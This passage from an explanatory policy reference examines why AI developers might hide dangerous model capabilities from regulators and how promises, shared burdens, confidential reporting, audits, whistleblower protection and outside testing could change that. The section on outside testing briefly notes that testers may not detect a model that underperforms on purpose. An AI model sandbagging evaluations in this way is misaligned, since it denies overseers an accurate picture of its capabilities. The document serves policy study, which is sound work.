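A regulator can still make narrower promises, such as revising its rules only on certain dates or not punishing a company for what it reports. These promises are easier to keep because they leave the regulator some freedom to deal with the danger, but that freedom also leaves companies some motive to hide the danger.

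### Promises that a safety regulator could keep

The next table shows the condition for hiding under several narrower promises. It uses the same invented figures as before, in which existing safeguards cost $40 million and stricter rules would cost the equivalent of $90 million today. The calculations are this reference's own.

| What the regulator promises | Burden escaped by hiding ($ million) | Benefit lost plus expected penalty ($ million) | Better choice |
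|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 45 | Hide |
| To impose the same total burden, but publish it in advance | 91 | 45 | Hide |
| To publish it in advance and divide it into four equal steps, when the developer could hide one step | 23 | 45 | Report |
| To wait one more period before changing the rules | 85 | 45 | Hide |
| To wait one more period, when a competitor has a 75 percent chance of causing the same change | 42 | 45 | Report |
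| To apply new rules to competitors too, which saves the developer $75 million in lost business | 44 | 45 | Report |
| To pay $50 million towards the safeguards of a developer that reports | 41 | 45 | Report |

Publishing the rules for each capability level in advance gives developers time to prepare and some assurance that nothing worse will follow. Anthropic, for example, described its ASL-3 safeguards before any of its models needed them. However, advance publication doesn't make honest reporting worthwhile for developers if the total burden stays the same.

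Dividing the burden into small steps helps more, because a developer whose model has just reached a new level then avoids little of it by claiming the model is one level lower. Claiming it is several levels lower would avoid more, but outsiders could disprove that more easily.

A published schedule can fail because whoever writes it has to guess what future models will do. Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. The new one covers only the next level, and GovAI reports that Anthropic considers anything further ahead "overly rigid". According to Karnofsky, the company had based its higher requirements on abstract ideas about what would make the risk low, not on what it could achieve. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and set requirements that are too weak, and developers know it would then have to tighten them.

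Regulators could also revise the rules only at fixed intervals, such as every two years. This would help mainly by giving competitors time to reach the same capability and report it, after which the first developer could no longer keep the rules loose by staying silent. The delay itself makes little difference to a large developer, which expects to still be operating when it ends.

Fixed dates can also encourage hiding just before a revision, as Japan's television standards seem to have done. No government would wait 18 months to respond to a model that could help someone start a pandemic, so the promise would need an exception for emergencies, which would leave developers with the least protection for the findings they have most reason to hide.

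### Sharing the burden

A developer that reports a danger may lose business to competitors that don't have to take the same precautions. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, for example, covered only Anthropic's models. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all the leading developers respond together. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer would stop training it and not release it. The other developers would stop work on similar models, and all of them would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

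Developers could do this voluntarily, agree to it by contract, or authorise a single auditor to test all their models and tell them when to pause. Governments could also require it by law. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is a good balance between what is desirable and what companies might accept, although they eventually want a legal requirement.

A developer that reports under such a scheme does not fall behind, but developers may be tempted to misuse it. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Companies might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett leave open which models count as "similar". They also warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could violate American or European competition law. Working through an auditor or regulator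 might reduce that risk.

If one developer's report stops work at every company, the others have a reason to discourage it, just as factory machinists discouraged their colleagues from working fast.

Governments could instead help developers pay for safeguards. The case for this is strongest when a developer needs protection against hackers working for other states. Karnofsky cites a paper by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security it defined was not yet possible and would probably require help from "the national security community". Without such help, a developer might have to choose between hiding a capability and stopping work.

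In the example, the government would have to contribute at least $46 million to make reporting the capability more profitable than hiding it, and give nothing to a developer it caught hiding it. Taxpayers might object, since the largest payments could go to the companies with the most dangerous models. In Ding's model, a subsidy for warnings can also increase the danger by leading competitors to speed up. Help with security is probably easier to defend than cash, because a developer can't use it to build a more capable model.

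### Anthropic separates its findings from their consequences

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its own policy so that an alarming finding would no longer automatically require it to stop work. Karnofsky, who led the redesign, thought the old policy had used one list of capabilities and safeguards for three purposes: to recommend what the whole world should do to make AI safe, to provide a framework for assessing Anthropic's models, and to put pressure on the company to improve its protections.

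The new policy separates these jobs. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt all of them if its competitors do not. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals for security and other protections. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

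Karnofsky argues that staff will find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report when the company has not attached unreasonable consequences to certain conclusions. Under the old policy, staff had to argue that Anthropic had met a particular standard. Now they are supposed to describe the risk, however large it is.

The danger is that nobody will act on the reports. GovAI's researchers point out that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have persuaded others to act. If Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies releasing the model, this "will not trigger the same reaction". The researchers had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they considered the change less important than some other critics did. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing similar reports.

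Karnofsky accepts that the pressure to improve safeguards may weaken, but doubts that the threat of a pause created most of it. In his experience, people made an effort because the company had publicly declared a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He also expects realistic goals to motivate people more, just as he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

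This is plausible for the ASL-3 safeguards, which needed cooperation from many departments. It is less reassuring for goals that turn out to be very expensive, because Anthropic can now revise them. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals because it failed to carry them out.

Some evidence suggests that honesty did become easier. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed the kind of finding about automated research that Karnofsky had worried about under the old policy. But Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold by then, and it may have disclosed the finding mainly to satisfy securities law.

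The redesign reduces only the consequences that Anthropic imposed on itself. Governments can also read the Risk Reports and may respond with stricter rules. Karnofsky thinks the change could even lead regulators to conclude that they can't leave safety to companies, and he agrees with that conclusion. A developer worried about new laws would have as much reason as before to play down the risk.

### How pilots report their mistakes

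Aviation regulators have long asked people for information that could get them into trouble. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the accident that led to the American reporting system. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to share the details with everyone else.

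The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the protections. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, and keeps no copy of it. The FAA does not ask for the original reports, and it may not use them to punish anyone. If it learns about a violation in another way, it can still investigate and record it. But it will not fine a pilot who has filed a report, or suspend the pilot's licence, if all of these conditions are met:

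- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The system does not protect reports of accidents or of crimes such as hijackings, bomb threats and drug running. NASA forwards these reports to the authorities with the names attached.

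By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. It now usually receives over 10,000 reports a month. According to the FAA, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management as of 2021. In a 2025 request to continue collecting the reports, NASA predicted "a significant loss of safety data" if the government removed the protections.

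These figures show that many people trust the system, but not how many of them would have reported without it. NASA also has an interest in defending its own programme, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the programme has prevented.

The reports have contributed to stricter rules, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. Pilots kept reporting their mistakes, probably because each report is only one of thousands. A pilot who stays silent can't expect to prevent a new rule, and any new rule will apply to other pilots too. The FAA can therefore learn from the reports without giving any one pilot much reason to hide a mistake.

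AI developers don't have this safety in numbers. O'Brien and colleagues expected most early reports about dangerous capabilities to come from five to ten companies. A single report could lead to a new law, and officials could often guess who had sent it even without a name. A regulator would also want to know which model was dangerous, so it could make sure the developer had protected it. The aviation system would probably work better for near misses, such as a safeguard that failed without causing harm.

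### Smaller penalties for those who confess

Authorities can also encourage reporting by punishing offenders less if they come forward. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) adds self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which offenders have only some chance of being caught.

In an invented example, inspectors catch one offender in five and fine each one they catch $1 million. A company that breaks the law would pay $200,000 on average. If it could confess and pay $190,000, it would do so, and would still have almost as much reason to obey the law. Kaplow and Shavell found that letting offenders confess for a slightly lower penalty saves the authority the expense of finding them, and gives them a certain penalty instead of the risk of a much larger one.

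Leniency for self-reporting works less well for dangerous capabilities. A government that reduces a fine loses only money, but one that waives safeguards leaves people exposed to a dangerous model. A developer that reports promptly may have broken no law, in which case there is no fine to reduce. A reduced fine would be more useful to a developer that had done something wrong, such as releasing a model without the required tests. Even then, the developer would have little reason to confess if it did not expect to get caught.

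Some American companies that checked their own compliance with environmental rules in the early 1990s, including the brewer Coors in a well-known Colorado case, had to pay fines for the violations they found. Several states responded by keeping companies' internal audits out of court, and others considered giving immunity to companies that reported and corrected their violations.

In December 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its own policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing*, usually called the Audit Policy. The agency normally bases part of a fine on how serious the violation was. Under the policy, it waives that part for companies that meet all the policy's conditions, and cuts it by 75 percent for those that meet every condition except finding the violation through systematic checks. It can still make a company pay the amount it saved by breaking the law.

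The NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for the metal-finishing industry, explains some of the other conditions. A company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. The policy does not cover violations that cause serious environmental harm or that closely resemble another violation at the same site in the past three years.

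The policy appears to have persuaded some companies to check their own compliance, but they disclosed mostly minor violations. These more often involved failures to report information, and less often involved emissions, than the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Companies may have disclosed small violations and hidden the serious ones, or companies that check themselves carefully may have fewer serious violations to disclose.

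The EPA has also had trouble checking who deserves the discount. Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* describes a 2022 evaluation in which the agency's inspector general concluded that the EPA lacked adequate controls to ensure that it screened electronic disclosures effectively.

If AI developers behaved the same way, regulators might receive many reports about minor faults and few about capabilities that could lead to stricter rules. A large number of reports would then not prove that the system was working.

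### Confidential reports about AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments more than they tell others. Governments, outside experts, and other developers that submit their own reports would receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of incidents and safeguards. Only governments would learn how developers build and train their models.

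A developer could ask for its name to be left out of the versions of its report sent to competitors and outside experts, though governments would still know who had sent it. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers could sometimes identify a developer from the tests it had run. If the system were voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually by reporting in good faith.

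Kolt and colleagues recognise that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's model would predict. They propose that if governments make reporting compulsory, they should also provide a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection against liability arising from the reports, and penalise misleading reports.

O'Brien and colleagues focus on getting reports to people who can defend against the danger. They propose a small government office with 15 staff and an annual budget of about $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. It would send reports about biological weapons to health officials, for example, and reports about hacking to the national cybersecurity agency. Developers would not have to reveal their training methods or model designs.

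The proposal calls for protecting companies from regulatory liability, leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation. Most of its detailed measures concern secrecy, such as exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. For liability, O'Brien and colleagues point to a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

These protections would make reporting less risky for developers, but a safe harbour does not stop a government from introducing stricter rules the following year. Kolt and colleagues want policymakers to use the reports to design better rules. Developers who expect those rules to be burdensome will still have a reason to hide what their models can do.

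O'Brien and colleagues make one suggestion that addresses this problem more directly. If Congress doesn't make reporting compulsory, agencies could sign agreements to use a report only for specified purposes, as far as the law allows. For instance, an agency could promise to use a report about hacking to patch software, but not to justify new requirements. Such a promise would not bind Congress, though, and officials might find it hard to keep if the danger was severe.

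Developers would also care about who received their reports. O'Brien and colleagues considered several places to put the new office, including two parts of the Commerce Department, the bureau that administers export controls and the US AI Safety Institute. They thought the institute might worry companies less because its parent agency was not a regulator. But because the department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, a developer might hesitate to send a worrying report to any part of it.

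### What governments have adopted

Both proposals built on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report certain test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and the European Union have since introduced their own reporting systems. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same kind of information that both jurisdictions expect from developers.

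California's system is closer to the aviation model because developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, while the state's attorney general seeks penalties. The office's public reports will leave out developers' names, but there are so few companies that readers may be able to identify them.

In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice have to give their most worrying results to the European Commission, which can also act against them. The FAA, which regulates pilots, avoided this conflict by having NASA receive pilots' safety reports.

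The US government's voluntary framework also gives officials early information about new models, but its text is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it limits what the government may do with that information.

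## Disclosure rules that make hiding harder

With the original invented figures in the condition for hiding, a developer would report a dangerous capability if it thought outsiders had more than a 56 percent chance of discovering it. Regulators can try to raise that chance, or increase the penalty for getting caught, without promising anything about future rules.

Most measures work against only some of the four ways to under-report. The ratings in this table are this reference's own.

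| Measure | Not testing | Weak elicitation | Favourable interpretation | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Results before and after safeguards | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Stated assumptions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits of a developer's records | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison between developers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

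### What an outside tester needs

If a developer wrongly claims that its model lacks a capability, an outside tester can disprove the claim by getting the model to show it once. Confirming a correct claim is much harder. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can only establish a minimum for what a model can do, because nobody knows whether the testers drew out everything it can do. Better elicitation may reveal more, as it did on Meta's hacking tests.

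To judge whether people could misuse a model, testers have to get more out of it than an attacker could, but they don't have to find its absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart think this may require a version without safety training, which will not refuse requests, and permission to train it further on the dangerous task. The developer must also keep attackers from stealing the model, since they could then retrain it themselves. Testers don't have this advantage over attackers with an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. Even with full access, testers may not match the hackers of a powerful state, and they cannot be sure of detecting a model that underperforms on purpose.

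Testers who suspect under-reporting also need a way to confirm that they have the same model that customers or the developer's own staff use, because the developer could give them a weaker one. They need the records of the developer's tests too, to see whether it left anything out. Someone who can only send questions to the finished product might find a hidden capability, but could not rule one out.

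### Government testers in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It still does some public work on methods. On November 24, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps its users, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

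Secret test results can still deter hiding if the officials who receive them are the ones a developer fears. But a developer that worries more about Congress than about the White House has less to fear from a test whose results stay inside the administration. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had also declined to produce key documents about its unpublished testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

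When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had not given the model to the British institute for testing, the first time it had skipped this step, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

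The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal on October 12, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same day that the institute would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

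The White House request shows that testers who depend on permission can lose access at short notice. It is not evidence of a ratchet, because the government, not the developers, asked for the delay.

Congress could give testers a legal right of access instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally. A developer could then no longer avoid outside testing by keeping a model to itself. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

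### Results before and after safeguards

Because safety training can hide a skill, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much harm would be possible if someone got around them or stole the model, and the results with safeguards show how well the safeguards work.

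To illustrate this, they compared four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for it to answer. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
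| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

Compliance rates alone don't show how dangerous a model is. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar rates, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so it would be more useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards. Chemistry scores alone aren't enough either, because o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same.

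Bowen and colleagues found gaps in developers' own reports. Anthropic had published only results from versions of its models that seldom refused requests, Google had published only results with safeguards, and OpenAI had published both kinds for o1. DeepSeek had published no safety results for its R1 model.

If developers had to publish both, they could no longer choose the more reassuring one. Officials would also have a better idea of what a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 could expose. But the requirement would do little about weak elicitation.

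### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would address weak elicitation and favourable interpretation by requiring developers to state and justify the assumptions behind any finding that a model is safe. A developer might assume, for instance, that its testers thought of every kind of attack a criminal would, or that a model that fails a practice task would also fail the real one. Outside experts would review the assumptions and justifications. If they found the justifications inadequate, the developer would have to stop high-risk work, even if the model had passed every test.

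Outsiders can disprove a specific assumption more easily than a general statement that the risk is low. A developer would also gain less from a low score if it weren't enough to avoid restrictions.

But Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop a lot of work. The outside experts might then feel the same pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic, where an honest answer could have meant a pause of several years. If they gave in, developers would have to write more but could still draw the same conclusions.

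### Rare audits need large penalties

An auditor with access to a developer's records can look for missing tests and compare the results on file with those the developer reported. SB 53 does not provide for such audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), but a developer that used none can report that.

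Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the law in *Trust but Verify*. They see it as a way to generate evidence for later policies, and describe it as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. They also think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. However, the ratchet effect gives developers a reason to hide evidence that will be used to shape later policies.

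Audits are expensive, so a regulator may be able to do only a few. The penalty for hiding must then be large enough to make up for the small chance that a developer will have to pay it. Suppose that only an audit can expose a hidden capability, that existing safeguards and stricter rules would together cost the developer the equivalent of $130 million today, and that openness is worth $30 million to it. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, hiding saves the developer an average of $117 million. After subtracting the lost benefit of openness, it gains $87 million before any penalty. It will pay the penalty only one time in ten, so the penalty must exceed $870 million to make hiding unprofitable.

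| Chance that an audit exposes the capability | Penalty needed to deter hiding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70 |
| 30% | 203 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 5% | 1,870 |
| 1% | 9,870 |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty for a single violation would deter a developer only if the chance of exposure were above 76 percent. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which would be enough to deter hiding if audits exposed one hidden capability in ten, but not one in twenty.

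Very large fines have drawbacks too. A small developer can't pay more than it has. A court also might not impose a huge fine without proof of intent, because a careless developer may report the same low score as a dishonest one. Intent is hard to prove, so a developer is less likely to have to pay the fine than to be audited.

Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreement carries out a September White House accord, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as part of a self-regulatory approach. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, who may not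 want to upset a client. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### Whistleblowers

Employees can know things an auditor would not find in the files, such as why a manager cancelled a test or who asked for a more reassuring conclusion. They are also among the few people who see a model that never leaves the company.

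Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but it is usually legal to build a model with a dangerous capability, or to test it badly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

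SB 53 goes further than ordinary whistleblower laws. A developer may not punish a protected employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, for instance by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

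Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always give another reason for firing someone. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who improves a model's hacking skills and has no safety role may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards critics had wanted.

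There appears to be no public case of anyone using SB 53 to reveal a hidden capability. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer in California sued the company, claiming it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Such a suit can also rest on older employment laws, so it does not show that the new protections work. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of whistleblower reports. In Europe, the Code of Practice also covers whistleblower protections, as METR notes in a guide to both sets of rules.

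### Comparing developers

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, a way for regulators to learn from similar firms. Suppose three local water companies each spend $100 a year per customer, and one finds a way to do it for $80. If the regulator then cuts that company's price to $80, the company gains nothing and would have done better to hide the saving. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two. The innovator still gets $100 and keeps the $20, while the price for each of the others falls to $90. A company's own costs no longer affect its price, so the ratchet disappears.

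The application to AI is this report's own. Suppose that five models of about the same age all score around 80 percent on programming. Four of them score between 55 and 60 percent on hacking, and the fifth scores 20 percent. The regulator can't tell whether the fifth developer is hiding something, but it has reason to audit that developer first. If targeted audits raised a hiding developer's chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent, the penalty needed in the earlier example would fall from $870 million to $70 million.

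A regulator could also presume that a model has the dangerous capabilities of similar models unless its developer proves otherwise. A developer would then gain less by hiding a result or skipping a test. Suppose the original figures in the condition for hiding apply, and there is a 70 percent chance that the regulator will impose the full burden on a silent developer because of what its competitors reported. The burden the developer can expect to escape falls from $91 million to about $27 million. Hiding would cost it $45 million in lost benefits and expected penalties, so it would report.

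This works only if the others report honestly. If all five developers test lightly, their low scores will look normal. They don't need an agreement to do this, since each can see that an unusually high score would draw attention to everyone. Machinists and car makers both had ways of discouraging colleagues or competitors from showing what was possible. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and Shleifer recognised that collusion could defeat his scheme.

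Real differences between firms are another problem. A rural water company, for example, has more pipe to maintain for each customer. Shleifer suggested adjusting for such differences where the regulator can observe them, and an AI regulator could adjust for a model's computing power and general ability. But a developer that removed material about viruses from its training data might have a truly low biology score, and would look just like a developer that had hidden a high one. The first developer could clear itself by giving outside testers full access.

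Comparison is least useful for the leading developer, whose model may have capabilities that no other model has yet. Comparison also requires developers to run similar tests in similar ways. Reed and colleagues reviewed the spring 2025 reports and found too little detail about methods to make such comparisons.

### Separating testers from rule-makers

A developer might be more open with a tester that could not tighten the rules. Pilots report safety incidents to NASA, which does not regulate them, for a similar reason. The UK AI Security Institute partly fits this description, because it tests models but has no power to restrict them.

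In the United States, the testers are closer to the people who impose restrictions. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics worried that politics might influence the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. The arrangement also means that a worrying test result can lead to a new restriction more quickly.

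The three bills in Congress would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department responsible for evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models, though MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave much of the checking to independent organisations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would instead have government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and have independent examiners check that companies followed them.

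Formally separating the testers from the rule-makers does little if the testers pass everything on, because a developer that expects its results to reach the rule-makers within a week has the same reason to hide them as before. But if the testers pass on nothing, the rule-makers can't respond to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Testers could instead tell the enforcement agency only whether a model needs safeguards under existing rules, and give lawmakers combined results from all developers. This would keep the fixed cost of crossing a threshold, which protects the public, while making it harder to trace new rules to one company's report. But lawmakers could often guess the company, as with anonymous reports, and emergencies would need an exception, as with fixed revision dates.

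Separation matters more when testers depend on the developer's staff to explain a strange result or suggest what to test next than when they can find a capability on their own.

### A duty to test as well as report

Harsher penalties can make developers less willing to find out what their models can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, for example, calls for real consequences for companies that hide known risks. A developer can avoid such a penalty by making sure it doesn't know about the risks.

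The following calculation is this reference's own. It extends the earlier invented example of a developer deciding whether to test, with the same figures. In this example, the law requires developers to report what they find. The regulator always notices a missing test, because developers must file a record of every test they run.

| Penalty for hiding a known result ($ million) | Penalty for not testing ($ million) | Developer's best choice |
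|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | Test, and hide a bad result |
| 250 | None | Do not test |
| 50 | 25 | Test, and hide a bad result |
| 250 | 25 | Test and report |

If there is no penalty for skipping the test, the developer stops testing once the penalty for hiding results exceeds about $67 million. Raising that penalty from $50 million to $250 million would therefore eliminate hidden results only because the developer would no longer run the test, and the developer itself would not know of the danger.

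A missing test record is easy to spot, so the penalty for not testing can be much smaller than the penalty for hiding results. But a developer could satisfy a duty to test with a superficial test, so the rules must also specify how hard the testers have to try. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to elicit as much capability from their models as realistic attackers could. SB 53 mostly leaves the choice of tests to the developer.
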